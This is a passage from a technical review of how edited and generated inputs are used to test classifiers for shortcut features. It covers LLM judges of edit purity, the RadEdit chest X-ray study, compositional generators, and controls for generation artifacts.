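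*VoirDire* (2026) considers how such errors affect a measurement. It separates the difference between a judge's scores for two versions of a text into the effect of the intended change, any accidental change to the quality the judge is supposed to assess, other unintended changes, and random noise. Checks should keep the unintended parts small compared with the intended one, but they don't have to eliminate them. The same edit may therefore be good enough for measuring a large effect but useless for measuring a small one.

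In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another. To test an explanation, they add the behaviour it names to the lower-scoring answer and remove that behaviour from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it. For one reward model, 48% of the explanations from their best model passed, compared with 36% of those from GPT-4o.

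Requiring both results gives some protection against errors that are the same whether a rewrite adds or removes the behaviour. If polishing the text raises the score in every rewrite, the removal will raise it too and the description will fail. But He and colleagues compare each rewrite with an original, as in the single-rewrite estimator, so polishing can also hide a real effect. If polishing adds two points and the behaviour adds one, a rewrite that removes the behaviour still raises the score by one point.

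They tried to improve the edits by having a model find the exact words that show the behaviour, then telling the rewriter to edit there. On 50 pairs of answers, GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 10 how well the edits changed the behaviour and preserved the rest. Compared with plain instructions, the new procedure raised the score from 9.38 to 9.60 for additions and from 7.97 to 9.32 for removals. The lower score for removals with plain instructions is another sign that rewriting errors can depend on whether the behaviour is being added or removed, though the additions and removals started from different answers.

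GPT-5-mini also wrote the edits it rated. A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also rated the new procedure as better, but some of the examples that He and colleagues print contain obvious off-target changes. In one, the rewriter was supposed to mention the source of the information, and it changed "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems." The question was what "are used for entertainment", so the plural may also have made the answer more correct. The score rose by 1.2 points, and it is unclear how much of the increase came from the added phrase. In another, the rewriter added a question about which type of wave the user meant but also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon.

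### Can a language model judge the purity of an edit?

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested this by planting known changes of meaning in 80 passages, such as "exactly 1.5 percent" for "roughly 1.5 percent". One version of each passage contained only the planted change. In another, a language model had also reworded the surrounding sentences but left the altered sentence unchanged. Four models then compared each version with the original and classified whether it preserved the meaning. The correct answer was always no, and the table shows how often they answered yes.

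| Judge | Planted change only | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

The same error was much easier to miss in a reworded passage. In one case, DeepSeek flagged the change from "often" to "always" but rated it minor and approved the passage. This is a reason to prefer local edits to complete rewrites, even if a rewrite reads better.

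The checklist covered changes in facts, qualifications, frequency, scope and causal claims. It helped all four judges, but may also have made them reject good edits. With it, GLM rejected about a tenth of passages in which only the heading had changed, and Kaliutau didn't test it on full paraphrases that preserved the meaning. The judges were small or mid-sized models, and stronger ones may do better.

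Klein's results show that judges can also be too strict. Two models judged 210 of CEBaB's human edits, all of which had changed the sentiment about food and left the sentiment about service unchanged, according to human labels. Both judges accepted only 41%. Some rejections may have been justified, because the judges also looked for other changes of meaning and loss of fluency. But a strict filter limits the conclusion to texts that are easy to edit, just as discarding unclear images limits it to clear ones.

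Judge models have trouble deciding even whether the target changed. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 people on edits meant to change a text's label. The most reliable judges came from a different model family than the rewriter and had no extra training on the dataset. Even with the best choice of judge, the share of edits judged successful differed from the share people judged successful by about 23 percentage points on average. Higher accuracy on the original classification task did not make a model a better judge.

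Placebo edits can give a developer some evidence that doesn't rely on a judge's opinion. Klein also made these edits, replacing neutral words with synonyms and changing neither the target nor the feature under suspicion. The study used simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and predicted, for example, whether a review praised the service. Klein trained them on reviews in which opinions of food and service usually matched. Among classifiers with nearly the same accuracy on one language model, changing only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 1% to 6%. Swapping in synonyms changes a review less than rewriting its opinion of the food, so this comparison probably understates the effect of rewriting itself, but the difference is too large for ordinary rewording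 to be a likely explanation.

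## Generators trained on the same confounded data

An image generator for a specialised subject often has to learn from the same kind of images in which the features are confounded, whereas a general language model learns from far more text than any one set of restaurant reviews. If collapsed lungs and chest drains nearly always appear together in the generator's training images, a request to remove the collapse may also remove the drain. The edited image then can't show which of the two a classifier uses.

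Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *RadEdit*, where they trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays from three datasets and used it to edit X-rays from other sources. They first tried LANCE, an existing method that changes the caption and uses no mask. The new caption was "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's stock phrase for a normal X-ray. When they used it to remove a collapsed lung, the edit also removed the drain. When they used it to remove signs of COVID-19, the edit also erased the marker that shows which side of the patient is which.

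They blame correlations that the generator had learned. They also suggest that it may make unfamiliar images look more like its training images, since it had never trained on the datasets they were editing. A narrower caption, "No pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung), didn't solve the problem. In their example, the collapsed lung was still there, most of the drain remained but looked more like a wire, and the edit had added a face and arms.

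The usual way of making an image follow its caption can make matters worse. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the noise once with the new caption and once with no caption, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\varnothing}+w\,(\varepsilon_{c}-\varepsilon_{\varnothing})$$

Here ε_c is the prediction with the caption, ε_∅ is the prediction without it, and w is a weight, often well above 1. If captions for healthy chests usually accompany images without drains, a large w exaggerates the absence of a drain along with the absence of disease. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) calls this attribute amplification. As a remedy, it divides the attributes into groups, such as those that should change and those that shouldn't, and guides each group separately.

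### Masks for what must change and what must stay

RadEdit uses two masks. The edit mask covers the region that should change, here the collapsed part of the lung, and the keep mask covers the region that must not, here the drain. The method has four steps:

1. Inversion. The program adds noise to the original X-ray and records a noisy version of it for every step, along with the corrections that lead from each version to the next. With the original caption, these records would reproduce the original image.
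2. Guidance inside the edit mask. The program then removes the noise step by step under the new caption. It applies the formula above only inside the edit mask, with w = 15, and uses the prediction without a caption everywhere else.
3. Restoration inside the keep mask. After each step, the program overwrites the keep region with the recorded version of the original, which undoes any change there.
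4. Filtering. A separate model, trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports, turns images and captions into lists of numbers. The program checks whether the image has changed in the same direction as the caption, and discards the edit if their similarity is below 0.2 on a scale that runs up to 1.

The area outside both masks can still change a little, which lets the edit blend into its surroundings. An older method, DiffEdit, changes only the area inside a single mask and can leave a visible border.

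DiffEdit also finds its own mask, by comparing what the generator predicts under the old and new captions. This saves work but brings the confounding back: when Pérez-García and colleagues asked for a mask of the collapsed lung alone, the result often included the drain. The automatic masks scored 18 for overlap with hand-drawn outlines, where 100 is a perfect match. RadEdit therefore relies on masks drawn by people, who can separate the drain from the lung.

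The method of inversion matters too. In another test, the experimenters added fluid to images of healthy lungs and checked whether the outline of the lungs had moved. They measured how much the output of a lung-finding program overlapped the true outline. The overlap was 95.5 on the original images, 93.9 after RadEdit's edits, 86.2 after RadEdit with an older form of inversion, and about 80 after LANCE.

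### Two tests and a control

Pérez-García and colleagues used RadEdit to test two classifiers they had deliberately trained on confounded data. The first, a COVID-19 detector, was trained on positive X-rays that all came from one collection and negative X-rays that all came from another, so markers and framing distinguished the classes as well as the disease did. They made 2,774 edited images by taking positive X-rays, removing the signs of disease inside boxes that came with the data, and leaving everything outside the boxes unchanged.

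The second was a detector of collapsed lungs, trained on a dataset in which only 1% of the images show a drain without a collapsed lung. The experimenters edited images to remove the collapsed lung and keep the drain. After filtering, they had 628 edited images with a drain and no collapsed lung, compared with only 16 such images in the real test set.

Each task also had a less biased classifier as a control. The COVID-19 control was trained on positive and negative images from the same collection. The collapsed-lung control was trained on a different dataset, and its training included outlining both collapsed lungs and drains.

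| Classifier | Accuracy on real, confounded test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, biased | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, less biased | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung, biased | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, less biased | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The correct label for every edited image is "no disease", but the biased COVID-19 detector still reported disease in about 19 out of 20 of them.

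The control makes two alternative explanations unlikely. If the edits had left the disease visible, or had damaged the images too badly for any classifier to read, the less biased classifiers should have failed as well. The control also helps address a third possibility, that the detector recognised pictures it had trained on. The collection had 3,736 positive images, of which 728 were set aside for validation and testing, so at least 2,046 of the 2,774 edited images came from positives in the detector's training set. But the less biased detector had also trained on positives from this collection, and it classified 76% of the edited versions as negative.

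Other explanations are possible. The two classifiers in each pair were trained on different images, so a trace of the editing process could cause errors in one but not the other. The edited sets also contain no positive images, so a classifier that tends to predict "no disease" would look robust. The close match between 74.4% and 76.0% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the first figure covers both classes and the second covers only one.

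The less biased lung classifier lost 12 points on the edited images. Pérez-García and colleagues think it still relied on drains to some extent, but faulty edits would have the same effect. Even if faulty edits explain all 12 points and lowered the biased classifier's accuracy by the same amount, 63 of its 75 lost points remain unexplained. Real X-rays also provide support. Rueckel and colleagues, whose set-up the experiment copied, had found that such classifiers do much worse on real X-rays with a drain and no collapsed lung. Even the 16 real images of this kind in the test set could serve as a check. The biased classifier should get about three of them right if its accuracy on such cases is about 18%, and about 15 if it is the usual 93%.

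The results show that the biased classifiers can report the disease when it is absent. They don't identify which features the classifiers use instead, because the edits preserve every other feature outside the edited region, including any that nobody thought of. The test also covers only one of the two missing combinations. The biased lung detector could be responding to either the disease or signs of treatment, in which case it would fail this test badly but still find every untreated patient with the disease.

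### Features that share the same pixels

Pérez-García and colleagues assume that the correlated features mostly don't overlap. This is reasonable for a drain, which appears as a pair of thin lines. Where the two masks overlap, RadEdit restores the original image last, so a strip of the original lung stays visible around the drain. RadEdit also works on a compressed code in which each cell covers 8 × 8 pixels, so it can't cleanly separate features less than 8 pixels apart.

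The assumption fails for the brightness of a tank photograph or the age of a face, since both affect nearly every pixel. No mask can cover a person's age without also covering their other features. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) make the same objection about X-rays in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, because a change of age or camera position alters the whole image. They add that hospitals often have no masks. An enlarged heart causes a related difficulty because it pushes into the area of the lungs. Pérez-García and colleagues say that current methods can't use it to test a program that outlines lungs.

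Masks remain useful where the feature is local and someone has already marked it. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) restricts its edits to annotated lesions for this reason. Masking would also be easy in HappyFaces if the word doesn't cover the mouth.

### Can a generator produce a combination it has never seen?

If masks won't work, the developer needs a generator that can make conflict inputs by itself. A generator that reproduced its training distribution perfectly could not do this, because conflict inputs never occur in fully confounded data. Any conflict inputs a generator does make are therefore errors in reproducing that distribution, and the developer hopes they are useful.

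Scimeca and colleagues built a method called DiffDiv on this hope. They trained diffusion models on fully confounded images like those in their card-sorting test, such as the coloured shapes, and sampled from the models after different amounts of training. They describe three phases:

- In the burn-in phase, many samples have new combinations of features, but the images are poor.
- In the originative phase, the images look more like the training data and some still have new combinations.
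- In the exact phase, the model reproduces the training data almost perfectly and new combinations become rare.

On the coloured shapes, the useful phase ran from roughly 10 to 100 passes through the training data. It came much later on two sets of face photographs, at about 450 to 800 passes for one and 1,000 to 1,200 for the other.

The next stage resembles DivDis. Scimeca and colleagues trained 100 classifiers together on the original images, adding a second term to the objective that rewarded disagreement on 3,000 generated ones. They tried five versions of that term. One penalised mutual information, as DivDis does. Two used other measures of how far two classifiers' predictions diverge, and the other two rewarded distance from the group's average prediction.

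The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that the method is "sufficient to remove dependence on shortcut cues". The table shows how many of the 100 classifiers still relied most on the shortcut, as a range over the five versions. Without the extra term, all 100 did.

| Images and shortcut | Disagreement on real conflict images | Disagreement on generated images | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy with generated images |
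|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes: colour | 84–99 | 89–96 | 100% | 76–92% |
| Faces: ethnicity | 62–94 | 77–98 | 92% | 76–84% |
| Celebrity faces: pale skin | 86–100 | 91–100 | 86% | 65–86% |

In every case, most classifiers still followed the shortcut. The generator only partly explains this, because real conflict images did little better. Some of the classifiers that did not follow the shortcut may have learned very little, because Scimeca and colleagues assigned each classifier to whichever feature gave it the highest accuracy, even if that accuracy was poor. In an earlier version of their work, one form of disagreement reduced the number of classifiers that relied on ethnicity to 54, but average accuracy fell to 59% on a two-class task, where guessing would give 50%.

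One good classifier in a group may be enough if somebody can pick it out with a few labels, as in DivDis. Whether the group contains one depends on the intended concept. With one version of the disagreement term, nine of the 100 shape classifiers relied most on size, two on outline and none on orientation.

Scimeca and colleagues also used data that a developer would usually lack. To find the three phases, they counted new combinations with a classifier trained on the full dataset, which included every combination. They suggest that a developer could instead find the right phase by watching the group's accuracy and diversity. They also chose the strength of the disagreement term using real images in which the features were not correlated, but a developer who had those images could simply use them as conflict inputs.

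More recent results are discouraging for cases like HappyFaces. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports an experiment in which generators learned from some of the 32 pairings of four shapes and eight colours, then had to produce the others. Adding pairings to the training data helped more than adding images of the same pairings. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) likewise finds that accuracy on unseen combinations falls as the experimenters withhold more of them, and that more data helps only a little. It attributes earlier successes to simple single-object scenes, where features varied continuously and the training images covered the combinations densely.

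Complete correlation is about the worst case for such a generator. With ten digits and ten colours, the training data would contain 10 of the 100 pairings, and each digit would appear in only one colour. Benchmarks are usually easier. One of the two benchmarks in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) has 160 combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour, and the generator trains on 120 of them. It also receives one example image of the combination it has to produce, which a developer with no conflict inputs would not have.

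How well a generator combines features depends partly on its type. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) finds that models trained to learn a continuous distribution combine features better than models trained to choose among discrete categories. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reports that plain diffusion models perform poorly when the desired images lie outside the distributions they learned from. This conclusion applies only to models with standard training that combine features only when generating, and the paper suggests that models designed to represent objects or causes separately may do better.

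### Building the separation into the generator

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, had already tried a design of that kind. They point out that if every zero in the training data is red, an ordinary generator can't make a green one. Their solution was to divide the generator into parts that each control one feature. One network draws the object's outline as a mask m, a second produces its surface texture f, and a third produces the background b. A fixed rule then combines them, where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel:

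$$x = m\odot f+(1-m)\odot b$$

During training, all three networks receive the same class label and together learn to produce an ordinary picture of that class. Afterwards, each can receive a different label. One of the published images has the shape of a mushroom, the texture of a barrel and the background of a grey whale. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet allow a billion combinations.

The training images don't determine which part of the generator should produce the mask, the texture or the background, so Sauer and Geiger added a constraint for each part. The mask must consist of values near 0 or 1 and cover between 10% and 90% of the picture. The texture must resemble a grid of small patches cut from inside the object, which removes the object's outline. The background must contain nothing that a separate program detects as an object.

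These constraints separate the features. When Sauer and Geiger removed either the texture or the background constraint, the pictures scored 198 and 196 respectively on a standard measure of realism, close to the 203 of BigGAN, the generator they had started from. But the mask had collapsed, and a single part was producing almost the whole picture. With all the constraints in place, the features were separated, but the realism score was only 130. Realistic output is therefore no evidence that a generator has separated its features.

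The design worked well on handwritten digits where the colours of the digit and the background both indicated the class. An ordinary classifier scored 10% on test digits with random colours, no better than guessing. Adding the generated images to its training data raised its score to 89%, so the generator must have separated the digit's shape from the colours fairly well.

Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that their method assumes the causal structure is known and that each picture has a clear object and background. They give medical images as a case where this fails. Even in ordinary photographs, the texture for a small bird high in the sky may include a lot of sky. And the method separates only the features its designers listed.

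### Learning from a few exceptions

If the correlation is incomplete, the generator can learn from the exceptions. In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) used digits whose colour matched their class about 95% of the time. Suppose that most 7s are red and most red digits are 7s. Their program collects the few red digits that are not 7s and learns to turn them into red 7s. Since the inputs and outputs are both red, it can learn to change the digit without changing the colour. Applying the same change to a green 4 should then produce a green 7. Two other networks, trained beforehand, penalise the program if the digit stays the same or the colour changes.

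Classifiers trained with the resulting images improved from 46% to 66% accuracy on coloured digits, and from 43% to 92% when the background colour was confounded too. In photographs of celebrities, only about 4% of the men had blond hair. Adding 10,000 generated images of blond men raised a hair-colour classifier's accuracy on this group from 71% to 80%. But if every red digit were a 7, there would be no red 4s or 9s to start from, so the program could not learn the change.

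Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) say in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* that generators which follow a label need unconfounded data, and they trained theirs on the exceptions in the training set. A diffusion model trained this way raised a classifier's accuracy on coloured digits from 70% to 80%. Repeating the exceptions in the training data instead raised it to 75%, so the generator helped, but it was extending conflict inputs that already existed.

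The same experiments show how leaving a feature unlisted can cause problems. Sauer and Geiger's method reached only 42% accuracy on these coloured digits, well below ordinary training, although it had reached 95% on the coloured digits in its own paper. In the new training set, digits 0 to 4 were also always thin and 5 to 9 always thick. The method has no separate part for thickness, so its shape network probably drew thin 4s and thick 7s in every colour. Other differences between the two experiments may also have contributed to the lower accuracy.

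### Does broader training data solve the problem?

A generator trained on more varied images than the classifier may have learned from combinations of features that are missing from the classifier's data. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026). They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one make of scanner, or from patients of one sex, and trained the generator on the full set of X-rays. The generator then altered test images to look as if they came from the other scanner or sex. It needed no pneumonia labels, so its training data are easier to collect than a labelled test set for every new scanner.

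The classifiers' changes in performance on the generated images correlated with their changes on real images of the same kind, at 0.93 for scanners, 0.85 for sex and 0.95 for both together. In the same three cases, the best simple distortions, such as blur or extra contrast, reached correlations of 0.30, about 0.47 and 0.44. For scanners in mammography, the correlation for generated images was 0.69, and performance fell less on them than on real images.

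These correlations pool results from different situations. Performance fell with one change of scanner and rose with the other, so getting those two directions right accounts for part of the 0.93. When Stammel and colleagues compared only the order of the results, the agreement for scanners was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Still, checking generated images against real ones provides much better evidence than judging them by their appearance. The generator's data were also confounded. In the test images, pneumonia was about three times as common with one make of scanner as with the other, and if the training images were similar, the generator could have learned to add signs of disease along with the look of a scanner. The close match with real results suggests any such effect was small.

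Training a generator on broad data helps most when two features are paired only because of how one dataset was collected. Other datasets won't have the same photographer's signature on every waterbird, and a general image generator will have learned from many unsmiling faces near cheerful words. But chest drains appear with collapsed lungs in many datasets, because doctors everywhere use them as treatment. The generator in *RadEdit* had learned from three other datasets, and it still removed the drain when used without masks.

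Adapting a broad generator to a specialised task can also bring the confounding back. Xing and colleagues take a generator trained on one collection of X-rays and adjust a small part of it to suit another, sometimes with only 10% of the new collection's images. They replace captions with explicit settings for age, sex, the direction of the X-ray and fluid around the lungs, because in their view captions give control only over associations. In one case, they add a setting for medical devices that the original generator lacked, so the generator has to learn what the setting means from the new collection. If devices and fluid always occurred together there, the generator could not learn which part of the image belongs to which, even with separate settings, for the reasons behind the impossibility results described earlier.

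Their measurements show such editing is still imperfect. When they changed only the direction of the X-ray, a checking classifier found the intended direction in 99.6% of the edited images but the original fluid status in only 73%. None of the three methods they compared it with exceeded 76%. Some of the mismatches may be the checking classifier's own mistakes. A developer can narrow this down by running the same classifier on unedited images, where any mismatch must come from the classifier or the labels.

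## Generation artifacts as a new cue

Suppose a program removes the smile from a photograph of a face and changes nothing else that a person could notice. The edited picture still differs from a real photograph because the program drew part of it. Any trace of this editing is a generation artifact, and a developer can mistake a classifier's response to the artifact for a response to the smile.

An off-target change in meaning alters what a picture shows, whereas an artifact usually doesn't. If an edit removes a chest drain along with a collapsed lung, a radiologist could find the mistake by describing both pictures. If a generator redraws a smiling face with the word HAPPY as the same smiling face with the same word, the description stays the same, but the copy will still carry a trace of the generator. A faint line around a repainted mouth is an artifact, but if it looks like a scar, it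 also changes what the picture shows.

### How edits leave traces

Some traces are visible, such as a hard edge around a pasted object, or a repainted region that is smoother than its surroundings or has a different contrast. Others lie in the image's frequencies, the patterns of light and dark that repeat across it at coarse (low-frequency) or fine (high-frequency) scales. Generators enlarge small internal arrays into full-size pictures, which can leave regular peaks at particular frequencies.

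These patterns can also identify the generator. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026) credits Marra and colleagues with showing in 2019 that each generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, leaves its own fingerprint. *PRISM* (2025) uses frequency information to identify which generator made an image. Its scores, which penalize both missed and false attributions, were 99% and 97% for two distinctive generators but 86% to 91% for Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, which have similar designs.

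A mask doesn't confine generation artifacts to the edited region. Most diffusion editors work on a compressed code for the whole picture, so the decoder redraws every pixel. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, separated the effects of these steps on a program trained to detect generated images.

| Image | Share the detector classified as fake |
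|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 1% |
| Photograph compressed and decoded, with no edit | 91% |
| Ordinary edit inside a mask | 89% |
| The same edit, with the original pixels put back outside the mask | 11% |
| Edit by a generator that does not compress the picture | 10% |

The detector responded mainly to the redrawn background. Putting the original pixels back creates a seam around the edit, but the seam had little effect. The keep mask in *RadEdit* probably doesn't prevent this kind of trace, because it restores the compressed code and the decoder still redraws the drain.

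Restoring the background also does not change the inside of the mask. When Nebioglu and colleagues showed the same detector only the edited regions, its accuracy was about 75% with or without the restoration. If the edited region is a mouth, a trace of the edit remains in the area an expression classifier should use.

Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, added noise to 1,000 photographs by inversion and had a diffusion model regenerate them. With small or moderate amounts of noise, the copies kept nearly the same content, yet the detector's average score moved from real to fake. They then exchanged coarse and fine patterns between photographs and copies, and found that the coarse patterns mostly determined the detector's answer. Blurring or compressing an image to remove its fine detail therefore does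 not reliably remove the trace of generation.

The detector was an unchanged general-purpose vision model with one simple trained layer on top. The vision model's ordinary features must therefore already contain information about the trace. A smile classifier built on such a model could use that information, but the detector's success doesn't show that it would.

The detectors in the two studies also responded to different traces. Compressing and decoding a photograph misled the detector in the table, but it reduced the accuracy of Cozzolino and colleagues' detector on photographs only from 97.9% to 95.5%. Even if one detector can't recognise the edited images, the classifier under test may still respond to them differently.

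### When only the conflict inputs are synthetic

The developer of a HappyFaces classifier already has images for the two matching cells, so generating only the two missing ones takes the least work. However, this perfectly confounds "synthetic" with "conflict", because every conflict input is synthetic and every other input is collected.

Suppose a classifier uses only the expression, with a = 2, and a trace of the generator lowers its score by 3.

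| Image | Source | Score without the trace | Actual score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY | Collected | 2 | 2 | Happy |
| Smiling, SAD | Synthetic | 2 | −1 | Sad |
| Unsmiling, HAPPY | Synthetic | −2 | −5 | Sad |
| Unsmiling, SAD | Collected | −2 | −2 | Sad |

The word has no effect on the classifier, but a developer who changes HAPPY to SAD on smiling faces will see the label flip and wrongly conclude that the classifier reads the word. All four labels together incorrectly suggest that the classifier requires both a smile and the word HAPPY.

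The scores are more informative. Let G be 1 for synthetic images and 0 for collected ones, and let g be the effect of the trace. In this design G = (1 − ET)/2, so the trace adds

$$gG=\frac{g}{2}-\frac{g}{2}ET$$

to the score. It distorts the constant d and the interaction c but leaves a and b alone. The earlier formulas correctly give a = 2 and b = 0, along with a false interaction of 1.5.

That works only if both conflict cells carry the same trace. If the developer typed SAD in a drawing program and used a generator only for the unsmiling mouths, the four scores might be 2, 2, −5 and −2. The formulas would then give a = 2.75 and b = −0.75, so the word would seem to have an effect in the wrong direction.

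Training on the mixture has a similar problem. If the developer labels all the images by expression, the rule "follow the word on photographs and reverse it on synthetic images" fits every label. A classifier that learned this rule would make no errors on held-out images from the same mixture, but it would still label a real photograph of a smiling person as sad if the photograph contained the word SAD.

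### *From Fake to Real*

*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) examines this failure in training. A training set might contain 100 photographs of waterbirds, 95 of them over water, and 100 of landbirds, 95 of them over land. Uniform balancing, a common remedy, would add 90 synthetic waterbirds over land and 90 synthetic landbirds over water, so that each combination has 95 images. The background alone would then no longer predict the bird, but a classifier could still predict it from the background and whether the image is synthetic. If it labeled birds over water as waterbirds in photographs and as landbirds in synthetic images, and did the reverse for birds over land, it would get 370 of the 380 images right.

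Additive balancing instead adds equal numbers of synthetic images for all four combinations. The background then has no predictive value among the synthetic images, but it is as good a predictor as before among the photographs.

Qraitem and colleagues prove that if the background predicts the label in the original photographs, no choice of synthetic images can make the label independent of background and source (real or synthetic) together. This is because adding synthetic images doesn't change the correlation among the photographs. The proof covers only the data, so experiments are needed to find out whether a classifier learns a rule that combines background and source.

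Their remedy is to train the classifier first on a balanced set of synthetic images and then on photographs alone. All the images in each stage come from the same kind of source, so the source can't help predict the label.

The test used pictures of dogs and birds in which 95% to 99.9% of each class had its usual background. The table gives accuracy on the combination of class and background where the classifier did worst, averaged over these levels of bias.

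| Training | Real test images | Synthetic test images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 30.6% | |
| Synthetic images only | 51.2% | |
| Both at once, additive balancing | 48.9% | 80.7% |
| Both at once, uniform balancing | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Photographs, then synthetic images | 59.6% | |
| Synthetic images, then photographs | 72.6% | 89.2% |

With additive balancing, the classifier's accuracy was 32 points lower on the real images than on the synthetic ones, as one would expect if it had learned to use the animal in synthetic images and the background in photographs. Part of that gap probably has another cause, since the two-stage classifier also did 17 points worse on the real images.

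The improvement seems to depend on finishing with the kind of image that appears in the test, as well as on keeping the sources apart. Training in the reverse order also keeps them apart, but it did no better than uniform balancing. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that the classifier overfits the synthetic images when they come last.

The balance of the synthetic set also matters. In a smile-detection task where gender was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy on photographs of faces was 58.9% without synthetic images. Training first on synthetic images with the same bias as the photographs raised it to 69.6%, and training first on balanced synthetic images raised it to 82.3%.

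None of these experiments had a complete correlation. With HappyFaces, the second stage would contain no exceptions, and nothing in it would stop the classifier from learning the word again.

### Controls for the trace

A developer can test for artifacts in several ways, each of which addresses a different explanation.

| Control | In HappyFaces | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same generator on both sides | Regenerate the matching images as well | The classifier responds to synthetic images differently from photographs |
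| Null edit | Have the editor replace a smile with the same smile | The editing process changes the output by itself |
| Several generators | Make the conflict inputs with unrelated programs | One generator's fingerprint changes the output |
| Broken link, same pipeline | Change TABLE to BOX instead of HAPPY to SAD | The edit changes the output whatever the words mean |

Using the same generator on both sides of the comparison is the image version of rewriting a text twice. In the example above, it would lower all four scores by 3. The classifier would label every face sad, but the scores would be −1 for both smiling faces and −5 for both unsmiling ones, which correctly shows that only the expression matters.

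Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this control in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They asked models that answer questions about images to count the legs of a three-legged peacock, or to name the shape of a diamond-shaped stop sign. Gemini, an image model, made these pictures, so Wang and colleagues also used it to generate or regenerate the ordinary ones. They gave both groups the same checks and final resolution.

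Two annotators who didn't know the intended answer then examined each picture and rejected 426 of the 936 candidate edits. Their reasons included visible borders, breaks in texture and ambiguous content. About 90% of the edits to colour and shape passed, but only 36% of the edits to the number of legs did.

In the study, putting 16 worked examples in the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on the edited pictures and 2.9 points on the ordinary ones. Without the control, the model might just have learned from the examples to treat Gemini's pictures differently.

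The two groups still did not match perfectly. In the colour and shape tasks, Gemini drew the ordinary pictures once but drew and then edited the others, so the edited pictures may carry a stronger trace, and the annotators could not reject pictures for traces they couldn't see. This probably matters little for most tasks, because a model that recognised an edit could infer that the usual answer was wrong but not which answer was right. The exception is the task about which way an object faces. All of its edited objects faced up or down and none of its ordinary ones did, so a model that recognised an edit could narrow six possible answers to two.

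A null edit, which sends an image through the whole editing process but asks for no change in content, could measure that remaining difference. In the HappyFaces example, a null edit of a smiling face with HAPPY would score −1, the same as the edited face with SAD, so the developer would learn that the word had no effect. Nebioglu and colleagues' detector classified the compressed and decoded photograph as fake, and that photograph is a null edit of part of the process.

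The null edit needs the same mask, amount of noise and caption strength as the real edit. Cozzolino and colleagues found that the detector's score rose with the amount of noise, so a null edit with less noise would understate the effect of the trace.

Using several generators only partly controls for generation artifacts. Cozzolino and colleagues trained a detector on images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested it on images from ten. Averaged across the ten, it scored a random generated image above a random photograph 98.8% of the time. It succeeded even on a generator that doesn't compress its images. Generators evidently share traces, so a classifier that responds the same way to conflict inputs from three of them may be responding to those shared traces. A classifier that responds differently across generators is more informative, because the difference shows that something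 besides the target feature matters. A few conflict inputs that were collected or made in a drawing program would be a better comparison than inputs from a fourth generator.

The last control in the table keeps the generator and removes the association under suspicion. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, used it on diffusion classifiers, which choose the caption that best helps a diffusion model predict the noise in an image. Shown an orange carrot beside a purple eggplant, such a classifier may prefer "a purple carrot and another object". The measure of this bias is

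$$\text{CAB}=\tfrac12(\text{share giving the other object's colour}-\text{share giving the right colour}+1)$$

so 0.5 means that the two answers are equally common. With fruit and vegetables in natural colours, the bias was 0.71 for the diffusion classifier and 0.88 for OpenCLIP, a standard model that matches images with text. When the image generator DALL-E 3 drew them in unnatural colours, it fell to about 0.36 and 0.37, and both models gave the right colour more often than the wrong one.

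Fathi and colleagues had used DALL-E 3 in the same way for five other properties, such as shape and material. They argue that if a hidden signature of the generator were causing the bias, the bias would have remained in the unnaturally coloured images. Its absence there does show that DALL-E 3 images don't produce it automatically. But the naturally coloured objects came from real photographs, so the comparison changed both the colours and the source of the images. Testing naturally coloured fruit from DALL-E 3 would have separated the two changes.

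The argument also doesn't rule out a trace that appears with only some properties. In the five other categories, OpenCLIP's bias ranged from 0.59 to 0.75 and the diffusion classifier's from 0.45 to 0.54. The diffusion classifier therefore had little bias to explain in those categories.

These controls compare inputs. Comparing classifiers, as *RadEdit* did with its less biased ones, helps to exclude a trace that would disrupt any classifier.

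### Training with a record of the edited region

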